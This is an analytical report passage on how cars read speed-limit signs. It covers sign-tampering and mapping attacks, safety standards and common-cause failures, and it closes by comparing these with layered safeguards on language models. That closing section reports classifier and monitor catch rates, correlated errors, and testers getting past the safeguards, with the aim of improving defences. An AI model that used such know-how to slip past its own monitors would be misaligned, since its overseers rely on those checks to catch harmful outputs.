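Having to go to the sign also deters attackers, though less so if they can leave a device there. Kühr and colleagues point out that someone has to be present only to mount their infrared display, and that the attacker can then switch it on remotely for a chosen car.

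The supervising driver is often the last defense. A driver will probably notice a false 130 limit in a town, but the road-class rule catches that error too. Neither helps much against a false 40 or 50, so the driver and the plausibility rules mostly catch the same errors.

The attacks on speed-limit signs described so far were all researchers' demonstrations. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a malicious attack could easily pass for an ordinary fault. In July 2026, a Tesla Cybertruck owner reported that his truck read a 25 mph sign as 55 and accelerated quickly in a residential area (Aregay, 2026, *Tesla Cybertruck Owner Reports That His Truck Incorrectly Read the 25 MPH*). The misreading was apparently accidental, and the report is a single owner's account. If somebody had altered the sign, the owner might not have noticed any difference.

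Ordinary errors are far more common than attacks. The best car in Thatcham's test was wrong at 9.7% of speed limit changes, so a driver who passes 20 changes a day would see about 700 wrong limits a year in that car. If someone had tampered with one sign in 100,000, an invented figure that is probably too high, the same driver would meet a tampered sign about once in 14 years. For most people, then, the checks are worth having because they catch ordinary errors. The danger is greater than this average at a place an attacker has chosen, such as the street outside a school, but someone determined to cause a crash there has simpler methods, including removing the sign.

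This reasoning does not apply well to satellite interference, which happens on most days in parts of the Baltic region, needs nobody near the car and affects every receiver in range at once. It usually produces a missing or absurd position, which software can detect if the manufacturer has planned for it. The car can then stop using the map's speed limit, rely on the signs it reads and tell the driver it has done so. In the Norwegian test, two of the three cars gave no warning.

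## Driving with detailed maps or mostly without them

A car that loses its satellite position can still detect the road with its sensors, but it may be unable to look up stored data about that road. How much it loses depends on the design. In a map-heavy system, a high-definition map already contains the lanes, signs and speed limits, and the sensors confirm or correct them. A map-light system uses cameras and a learned model to interpret the road live, and has only a coarse navigation map. The design also affects whether the car has anything to compare a sign with.

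### Who uses which design

Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis with detailed maps. In March 2026 it had about 3,000 cars in 11 American cities, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", meaning an initial estimate of the road before any sensor data arrives. The software treats it as one more input beside the cameras, radar and lidar. Because the map already stores the permanent road, the onboard computer can focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

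Waymo's software also keeps signs and speed limits as explicit data alongside its learned model, according to Dolgov. This makes checking easier, because a program can compare two numbers more easily than it can compare a number with the inner state of a neural network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using such data to check the system while the car drives. A separate validation layer tests each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer presumably needs a speed limit for the test, and could approve the wrong speed if that limit is wrong.

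Tesla's supervised driving system is the best-known design that works mostly without detailed maps. Tesla says that eight cameras feed a neural network trained to imitate good human driving, and that GPS and motion sensors help locate the car. The system uses neither lidar nor high-definition maps. Several Chinese carmakers, including XPeng and Li Auto, have also promoted city driving without high-definition maps since 2024.

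A "mapless" car usually still has some map data. It needs a navigation map to find its route, and Tesla's system also takes speed limits from map data, so an outdated limit can mislead a "mapless" car too.

Mobileye's map, which is built from fleet data, lies between the two designs. Mobileye (2026) says it covers more than 95% of public roads in the United States and Europe, with data from over 8 million vehicles that drove 34 billion miles in the previous year. The map records lanes, signals and the average speeds at which people comfortably drive. The carmaker Stellantis plans to use it in some models from 2027.

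### How a car draws its own map

A car without a detailed map still has to know where the lanes are. It can work this out through live map construction:

1. Cameras around the car take pictures at the same moment.
2. A neural network combines them into a view from above, using each camera's known position and angle.
3. The network outputs lines, each with a label (lane divider, road boundary or pedestrian crossing) and a confidence score.
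4. The software drops the lines with low scores, and the planner looks for a path through the rest.

This works where a stored map is missing, old or wrong. But a live map of this kind contains no speed limits, so the car still has to get them from signs or a navigation map.

Waymo's model also produces high-definition maps from sensor data, so the technique isn't exclusive to map-light cars. The designs differ mainly in when they make the map. A map made in advance can be checked before a car relies on it, while a car that draws its map as it drives has to use it within a fraction of a second.

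### Shadows that hide the edge of the road

Live maps can also be attacked. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for ordinary-looking changes to a road, such as shadows or wet patches, that make the software draw the wrong map. Its method, MIRAGE, starts from real photographs and alters them with an image generator trained on driving scenes. It adjusts the generator's internal code for each picture in small steps, keeping the changes that most damage the map. MIRAGE also gives the generator the true road layout so that the lanes stay in place, and a text prompt can steer it towards "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface".

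The team attacked MapTR, a widely used live-mapping model, using scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving footage filmed with six cameras. They used 100 scenes for each of two goals and assumed the attacker knew MapTR completely.

| Goal | Road boundaries detected per scene, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove real boundaries | 8.14 | 3.44 |
| Add false boundaries | 9.0 | 10.9 |

The removal attack suppressed 57.7% of the detections. A simple path planner using the damaged map then crossed a road boundary in 52% of scenes. When MIRAGE added boundaries, the planner stopped early or swerved in 33% of scenes.

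The paper's finding that the removal attack corrupted 96% of planned paths means less than it seems, because it counts every path that became even slightly worse by the planner's own measure. An older attack that used printed-style patches and removed only 19% of detections corrupted 95% of paths by the same count.

MapTR is also unreliable without an attack. It missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered samples, though most of these errors were minor. The planner left the road in 24% of the 50 samples with the most missed elements. MIRAGE therefore makes an existing weakness worse, which makes the result more believable.

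Common filters offered limited protection. A filter that smooths out isolated pixels restored 81% of the boundaries that conventional pixel noise had removed, but only 36% of those removed by MIRAGE. Two AI models judged 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's images realistic, but they often disagreed about individual images, and these figures don't measure what a human driver would notice.

Nearly all the tests were digital. For the one physical trial, team members copied the main patterns in chalk on a closed university road and drove over it with a camera on the roof of a Tesla Model 3. MapTR, running on the recorded video, missed a real lane divider in one case and drew a nonexistent pedestrian crossing in the other. This shows that such an attack can work outside digital tests, but not how often. The car only carried the camera, so the trial did not test Tesla's software.

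### Why a live map can't check the camera

If a car reads 85 from a 35 sign altered with tape and saves 85 to its own map, the map will match the reading. The match is no evidence that the reading is correct, because both values come from the same image.

Many stored maps also depend on cameras, including the one that Google updates from Street View. Such a map can still serve as a check, because its picture comes from another camera on another day. If the survey car passed before anyone put tape on the sign, the map should list the limit as 35. Even a map made with the same model of camera can reveal recent tampering, but it helps much less with a sign that this model always misreads.

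So a useful second source has to observe signs at a different time from the live camera, read them in a different way, or preferably both.

### An altered sign, a new limit and a changed road

The table shows what each design would probably do in three situations. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published its full rule for settling conflicts, so the entries are based on the companies' general descriptions of their systems.

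| Event | Map-heavy car | Map-light car |
|---|---|---|
| Tape makes a 35 sign read as 85 | Finds 35 in its map and detects a conflict | Reads 85, but may find 35 in its navigation map |
| A crew lowers the limit from 65 to 45 | Must accept the new sign over its map | Reads 45 like any other sign, if it sees it |
| A roundabout replaces a junction | Must notice that its detailed map is wrong | Draws the roundabout live, but may follow an old route or limit |

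There is little evidence on how either design handles altered signs. Waymo's two posts report no tests with them, and Tesla's list of tested scenarios doesn't include them. A learned driving model might not drive at 85 on a street lined with houses, because nobody in its training videos did. Tesla's system already has a function called "vision max speed" that raises the car's maximum when the detected limit seems too low. But loosening the link between sign and speed also makes a car less likely to obey genuine low limits, which Tesla's system often exceeded in the Belgian test. It also doesn't reliably protect against a misread sign, if the Cybertruck owner's report of sudden acceleration is accurate.

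Electronic signs are a good test of how a car handles new limits, because a map made in advance can't include what they will show. Tesla reports that its system passed 3,471 of 3,539 tests with digital speed signs in six European cities, or 98.1%. In one daytime group it passed only 215 of 248, or 87%. The pass rate for ordinary stop signs was 92.9%, surprisingly low for such a distinctive sign. A test counted as a failure only if the safety driver intervened, so small speeding errors may be missing from these results.

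The clearest evidence about changed roads comes from a recall.

### Waymo's recalls

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists these events and says the cars either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled all 3,871 of its fifth-generation systems. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* found no reports of injuries or deaths.

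The filing doesn't mention maps, so we can't conclude from it that an outdated map caused the errors. But the Phoenix closures had been planned, so the cars could have avoided the ramps without reading any signs if they had been given that information beforehand. Waymo's remedy includes new software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it detects a possible one, and operational changes that help identify planned zones in advance.

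Twelve of the 13 listed events fell on two days, as one would expect when cars with the same software and the same map meet the same closure. A human driver who misses a sign doesn't make the next driver miss it, but a weakness in the shared software or map can send car after car into the same roadworks until the company steps in.

An earlier recall concerned flooded roads. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep on a road with a 40 mph limit, and drove on at reduced speed. Kurrant's *Why Real-Time Environmental Data Infrastructure Is the Unsolved Problem*, a company blog post, reports that the fix included new maps and infers that the old map had influenced the car's decision. That inference may go too far, because the car had detected the water and its mistake was to keep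 driving.

These recalls don't show that map-heavy cars are worse, because a driverless car has nobody on board to correct its mistakes. When a supervised Tesla misses a closure, the driver can steer away, and the error may never reach a regulator.

### Cost, coverage, freshness and redundancy

The first argument against detailed maps is that they take work to make. Mobileye describes conventional mapping as partly manual, rarely updated and more precise in global coordinates than a car needs. A car that relies little on detailed maps can in principle drive on any road the day it goes on sale. Tesla's tests give this some support, since the company says it hadn't trained the system on any of the six city routes.

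Waymo replies that AI now keeps its maps continuously updated, but it doesn't say how soon a new sign appears on the maps in its cars. Work other than mapping also slows its expansion. Dolgov said London and Tokyo would require new data, some specialisation and validation before passengers could ride there.

Fleet-built maps are a credible way to improve both coverage and freshness. Mobileye explains that a car approaching roadworks may already have information about them because other cars have reported the orange warning signs and the traffic moving out of a closed lane. The first cars to arrive won't have such reports.

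The best argument for a map is that it gives the car a second source of information when a lorry hides a sign or fog hides the whole road. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI can't make up for poor sensing or for the lack of a detailed map. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would also protect Waymo's lead. Waymo's rivals can fairly object that a second source adds its own errors, and that the car then has to choose which source to use.

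Dolgov accepts that a model that goes straight from camera images to a driving path can drive well in normal conditions, and may be enough when a driver is supervising. He considers it far short of what a car needs without supervision. Tesla disagrees, and said in early 2026 that its robotaxis in Austin were running without a safety driver.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for speed limits. The expensive part of a high-definition map is its precise lane geometry, but checking a 35 sign requires only the speed limit for that street. A car that drives mostly without detailed maps can easily store that number. The number provides a real check if the car uses it and didn't get it from its own camera a moment earlier.

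### The UN rules for driverless systems

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists two texts, a Global Technical Regulation and a parallel UN Regulation, No. 185. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

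The rules center on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists three kinds of testing (virtual, on a track and on real roads), a safety management system and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

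According to that summary, the system must perform the entire driving task safely. The summary mentions no required type of map and no pass mark for reading signs, such as the EU's 90% for speed assistance. The driving task includes obeying traffic rules, so a manufacturer would have to explain how the car gets its speed limits and what happens when a sign or a map is wrong. Waymo could point to its stored map and Tesla to its cameras, and the authority would have to judge each argument on its evidence.

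This leaves room for new designs, but relies heavily on the people who assess the safety case. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and said they should not be taken as definitive validation of the technology.

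## Sign misreading in the safety case

A carmaker selling a cruise control that sets its speed from road signs needs an argument that the function is safe enough. The argument has to cover cases where the camera works as designed but still reads 30 as 80. ISO 21448 is the international standard for this kind of failure.

### What ISO 21448 covers

An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken cable or a software bug. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with systems that have no such fault but aren't good enough for the situation. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

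A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. As an example of a gap, ISO (2022) describes an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, so the car can't process it. A camera that can't tell a worn 3 from an 8 is an example of a technical limit.

An insufficiency does no harm until something in the traffic situation, which the standard calls the triggering condition, activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, a 2024 paper, describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curves. The system works as intended until it meets a slower car on a curve, which the radar detects late. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes.

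The manufacturer also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Some misuse triggers dangerous behaviour directly, as when a driver switches on a highway function in town and the car ignores a stop sign. Other misuse only makes an error harder to correct, as when a driver has stopped watching the road and doesn't notice that the car is accelerating to 80 in a 30 zone.

ISO 21448 sorts all situations into four areas:

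| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The car reads a clean 50 sign | The car copes with a situation nobody has tested |
| Hazardous | The camera reads lorry stickers as limits, and the engineers know it | A misreading that the engineers haven't come across |

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how safety work shrinks the known and unknown hazardous areas. Finding an unknown hazard makes it known, and engineers can then fix it to make it safe. Because they can't list the unknown hazards, they have to look for them through driving and simulation, and argue that few remain.

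The cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. Specify the function and its limits.
2. Identify the hazards and set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per kilometre.
3. Look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them.
4. Improve the system, restrict where it works, hand control to the driver or make misuse harder.
5. Test the known scenarios, then search for unknown ones.
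6. Decide whether to release the function, and monitor it on the road.

If a step reveals an unacceptable risk, the engineers change the specification and go through the cycle again.

### A cruise control that follows signs

The standard applies especially to emergency systems and to driving automation from level 1 upwards. Cruise control that manages the speed while the driver steers is level 1. The table shows an invented example of part of an analysis.

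| Triggering condition | Hazard | Measure | Evidence that would close the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30 sign on a side road faces the main road | The car brakes in fast traffic | Check which road the sign belongs to; ease off gently | Recorded drives past several thousand such junctions |
| A faded 30 looks like 80 | The car speeds up in town | Road-class rule; driver confirms any rise | Tests with photographs of worn signs, and a trial of how often drivers confirm a false rise |
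| An old map tile lists 80 where the limit is now 50, and a lorry hides the new sign | The car keeps to 80 | Faster updates; less trust in old entries | A random sample of map limits checked on the street, sorted by age |
| A lorry carries an 80 sticker | The car slows on a motorway or speeds up in town | Reject signs that move with the traffic | Drives behind lorries with stickers from several countries |

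"Close the item" means showing that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion. Suppose the criterion allows one false acceleration per 10 million km. The car passes one speed-limit sign per kilometre, and the camera reads one in 10,000 dangerously high. The checks then reduce the number of errors:

| Stage | False rises left per 10 million km |
|---|---|
| Camera reading | 1,000 |
| After a road-class rule that stops 95% | 50 |
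| After a map comparison that stops 90% | 5 |
| After driver confirmation that stops 90% | 0.5 |

The function passes in theory, but drivers tend to overlook the same plausible errors that get past the road-class rule. If drivers stop only half of these errors, 2.5 remain and the function fails.

Testing the complete car would avoid this assumption but would take years. To show with 95% confidence that false accelerations occur less than once per 10 million km, the manufacturer needs about 30 million km without one. A thousand test cars, each driving 15,000 km a year, would need two years to drive that far, and a major software change could make the results obsolete. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to test the parts separately and multiply the results, which works only if the parts fail independently.

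Published SOTIF analyses that give failure rates for sign recognition are hard to find. The closest is the risk scoring in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, which follows an older method, failure modes and effects analysis. This method normally rates a failure by its probability, its severity and the chance of detecting it before it causes harm, but the designers left out the chance of detection because their system works in real time.

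That is reasonable for a classifier on its own. But in a car that checks the camera's readings, a ranking that leaves out how likely an error is to be detected gives too little weight to plausible errors, such as reading 50 in a 30 zone.

*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes errors in road tests of a Vauxhall and a BMW but gives no failure rates. Errors occurred with small signs and with stickers on the backs of vans and lorries. According to the paper's analysis, the camera's value appeared to have overridden a correct limit from the map. In SOTIF terms, the sticker was the triggering condition and the camera software reached a technical limit. The rule for choosing between the camera and the map was arguably a gap in the specification, because it let a poor reading replace a correct map entry.

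### Who is responsible for tape on a sign

Faded paint and black tape can produce the same misreading, but the standards treat accidents and attacks separately. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and its definition of misuse excludes use intended to cause harm. The standard also excludes "feature abuse". *Road vehicles*, ISO's listing of the final draft, gives the example of a driver using a fake hand to fool a hands-on-wheel sensor, which is different from a stranger altering a sign.

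ISO 21448 covers the effects of the car's surroundings, including passive infrastructure. A metal road sign is passive infrastructure, even with tape on it.

Cybersecurity has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It covers electrical and electronic systems in vehicles, including their components and interfaces, so it applies to the camera but not to the sign. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) points out that even roadside radio units fall outside the standard.

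UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval. Manufacturers must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks they find and test the protection. They must also report on new attacks at least once a year. An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, including false satellite signals and manipulation of the information a sensor collects.

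The annex does not mention road signs. Its example of sensor manipulation is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. It lists preventing and detecting unauthorized access as the remedy, which would not protect against tape on a sign. For falsified driving data, such as mileage, the annex suggests comparing several sources of information. Comparing the car's reading of a sign with a map can expose a misreading in the same way.

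The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so it can't ignore a threat just because the annex leaves it out. UNECE's *Summary of Vehicle Cyber Security Workshop* (2022) likewise says the annex should not become a checklist. McAfee published its tape test in 2020, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue today that the risk was unforeseeable. It could still argue that tape on a sign isn't a cyber threat, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components.

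| Cause of a wrong limit | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Broken camera cable | ISO 26262 |
| Faded digit or lorry sticker | ISO 21448 |
| Forged map update | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |
| False satellite signal | UN Regulation 155 names it |
| Tape on a sign | Arguably ISO 21448 or UN Regulation 155, but neither names it |

The rules therefore cover altered signs at least in part. The practical danger is that the safety team leaves them to the security team because the alteration is deliberate, while the security team leaves them to the safety team because nobody has touched the car's electronics.

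Researchers have proposed closing this gap through safety analysis. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses the SOTIF cycle to find which parts of a system fail when an attacker compromises a sensor. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that research usually treats such attacks as a cybersecurity problem, but argues that malicious signs are part of the environment a car drives in.

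This approach makes sense for the technical work, because the same tests and remedies often apply to worn and altered signs, but it works less well for estimating risk. A manufacturer can count faded signs and expect a similar number next year, but the number of altered signs depends on what people decide to do. Security engineers instead estimate attack feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry out the attack, which is high for an alteration that takes only two inches of tape.

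### Revisions and the specification for AI

ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, and ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is under review. A companion to ISO/SAE 21434, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, covers how thorough the security work should be. HORIBA MIRA's *Global Platform Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) says PAS 8475 adds the concept of targeted attack feasibility, which ISO/SAE 21434 lacks.

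ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends the safety standards to AI in vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 and marked it for revision 14 months later. According to the introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft, the document applies to AI that performs a function and to AI that acts as a safety mechanism. It would therefore cover a neural network that reads signs as well as one that checks whether the signs are real.

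The draft tailors ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and includes an annex on redundant designs. Its table of related publications omits ISO/SAE 21434, so it doesn't appear to specify who is responsible for an altered sign.

### What a second source is worth

If the camera and the map are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold for common-cause failures, in which one event makes both fail.

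The beta-factor formula is a standard way to include such failures. It divides each source's failure probability q into a shared part, βq, and an independent part, (1 − β)q. The probability that both fail is then about

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q = 5% and a tenth of failures are shared (β = 0.1), this gives 0.5% + 0.2% = 0.7%, almost three times the figure for independent failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both wrong, if each is wrong 5% of the time | Both wrong, if each is wrong 1% of the time |
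|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 0.50% |

As the sources become more accurate, shared causes account for a larger share of their joint failures. Cutting each source's error rate from 5% to 1% reduces joint failures 25-fold if the sources are independent, but only 6.5-fold if a tenth of their failures are shared. At that point, separating the sources reduces joint failures more than improving either one.

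The figure of 0.7% still doesn't show how often an error goes unnoticed. If the camera reads 80 and the map lists 60 on a road with a limit of 50, both are wrong, but the car can detect the conflict. Only agreement on the same wrong value is invisible. Suppose independent errors fall evenly on four wrong values, while a shared cause always gives both sources the same one. This is what happens at 10,000 places:

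| Result | Independent errors | A tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,070 |
| One wrong | 950 | 860 |
| Both wrong, different values | 19 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same value | 6 | 55 |

Unnoticed errors are about nine times as common when a tenth of failures have a cause shared by the camera and the map. Yet the car would report fewer conflicts between the two, 875 instead of 969. A manufacturer that judged its system by how often they agree would think the version with shared causes was better.

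The camera's 5% error rate doesn't apply to a sign altered with tape. If the tape makes the camera misread the sign every time, an independent map is still correct in 95% of cases, and it helps in those cases if the car acts on the conflict between the two.

The shared causes that matter most for speed limits are:

| Shared cause | What it links | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier's classifier | The camera and a fleet-built map | Require map reports from another type of camera |
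| One official database | The map and a roadside broadcast | Take the broadcast value from the electronic sign itself |
| One position fix | The map's limit, the road-class rule and the list of legal limits | Check the position with lane markings and motion sensors |

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from N-version programming, the older practice behind the voting sign classifiers. Voting would work extremely well if separately written programs made independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson reported a test of that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

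Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple missile-defense program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of an extensively tested reference program.

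Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer in 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the actual number.

Copying between classmates doesn't explain this, because all the common faults analysed affected programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were hard. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The student with the most experience of real-time software made several of the same mistakes as the rest.

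Knight and Leveson were cautious in their conclusions because they had tested only one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. They concluded that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but less so than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of the method criticized the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it.

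*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reported a milder result, with 61 distinct faults in twenty programs and fewer than 12% of them correlated. Most of the correlated faults were trivial, and proper testing would have found them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the teams' development environments would do little to reduce shared failures. The question has become more practical again because language models make extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

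A camera and a map should be more independent than these programs. All 27 programs received the same input, whereas a map maker may get a limit from a legal order rather than a camera image. Two neural networks that read the same camera image are more like the programs in the experiment. But a camera and a map can still produce the same error if they share a specification. If the engineers forget that a limit applies only to lorries, both systems may apply it to a car.

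A carmaker can measure this dependence instead of guessing β by recording the true limit, the camera's reading and the map's entry at each place where the limit changes. With error rates of 5% each, the camera and map would both be wrong at about 25 of 10,000 places if they failed independently, and at about 70 if they shared a tenth of their failures, which is a large enough difference to detect. Covering 10,000 places takes 25,000 km of driving if the limit changes every 2.5 km.

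The same method can't confirm that very rare failures are independent, such as one false acceleration in 10 million km. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make this argument about software that must be extremely reliable. They also reject treating independence as an axiom, because the arguments for it are too weak. A safety case that multiplies small failure rates should therefore allow for shared causes, even if none has appeared in testing.

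## What sign checks suggest about layered safeguards on AI models

Companies that make large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also use several imperfect checks to guard against a system's mistakes. The mistakes they most want to prevent include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish figures on how well their checks work. The parallel with road signs is an inference, not a finding by either company.

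### How the layers work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, describes five layers:

1. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.
2. Fast classifiers scan every conversation for biology and computer security. In the larger models, some of them read the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, and can pause an answer.
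3. A slower model examines the conversations that the classifiers pick out, and blocks answers that break the rules.
4. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns in each account, and the company can restrict or ban its owner.
5. Vetted researchers can get access with looser limits.

The table shows some published rates. The figures for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran the outside tests.

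| What the test measured | Harmful requests handled safely or caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals, severe biology | 94.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra's own refusals, severe biology | 99.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 monitoring, biology | 94.8% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 monitoring, computer security | 80.6% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, outside biology test | 66.2% | 1% |
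| GPT-6 Astra, outside biology test | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Each test used its own prompts, many of them deliberately difficult, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better safeguard.

Refusals are much rarer in everyday use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers added refusals in about 19 of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38%). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that would have refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. Testers still found ways past both companies' safeguards. They succeeded once in about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's later version, and in every round of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6's computer-security safeguards.

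### Do the layers fail together?

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 5.7% of the severe biology prompts unsafely, and the monitoring system missed 5.2% of its own biology test cases. If both rates applied to the same requests and the errors were independent, 0.3% of harmful requests would get past both. If the monitor missed only requests that the model also answered unsafely, 5.2% would get past both, about 17 times as many.

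OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, but Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately and still made the same mistakes.

Language models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore become less useful as checks on each other than their accuracy suggests.

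Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Averaging doesn't help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three well-known models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. If the errors are equally large, the average of n forecasters with correlation r is worth

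n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

These studies measured exam answers and forecasts, so applying them to safety filters is an inference. A filter also has only two possible answers, block or allow, so two filters that are both wrong about a request always agree. The important question is how often they are wrong about the same requests.

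Cunningham and colleagues tested this more directly on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information. They compared a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations of the model it protects, with two classifiers that read the conversation. The probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier let through fewer harmful answers than combining the two classifiers. The team chose the weights on the same data it used for testing, which makes the combinations look better than they would on new data, but equal weights did almost as well.

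This matches experience with road signs, where a second neural network given the same image adds less than a source with different information, such as a map.

The comparison is weaker for how the layers' results are combined. A car has to settle on one number, but a chatbot can refuse a request as soon as any layer flags it. Only one layer then has to detect a problem, but false alarms add up. Five independent layers that each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests would together refuse 4.9%.

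When layers are arranged in stages, the slower check runs only on what the fast one flags, so the fast one has to be very sensitive. In Anthropic's trial, the fast stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the slower check, and the system would have refused only about one in 110 of those requests.

### Large errors and small ones

On a street with a 30 km/h limit, a plausibility check can stop a false reading of 130 km/h but not one of 50 km/h. Safeguards on language models show a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra answered 0.2% of severe biology prompts unsafely, but 3% of dual-use prompts, which concern knowledge useful for both research and harm.

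A newer method has the same pattern. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues had Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after answering. With false alarms in 1% of cases, Claude flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, but only 78% of everything that classifier had flagged.

However, a classifier only makes severe errors rarer. It sets no firm upper bound on harm, unlike a list of legal speed limits, which rejects a reading of 190 every time.

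Small errors can also add up across an AI model's answers in a way that misread signs in separate cars do not. Several answers that each look acceptable may together give someone serious help, which is one reason to look for patterns across conversations as well as at single answers. However, OpenAI expects that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated help over many steps. If so, one missed answer may do little damage, whereas a car that wrongly speeds up outside a school even once can kill someone.

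### Rules that go out of date

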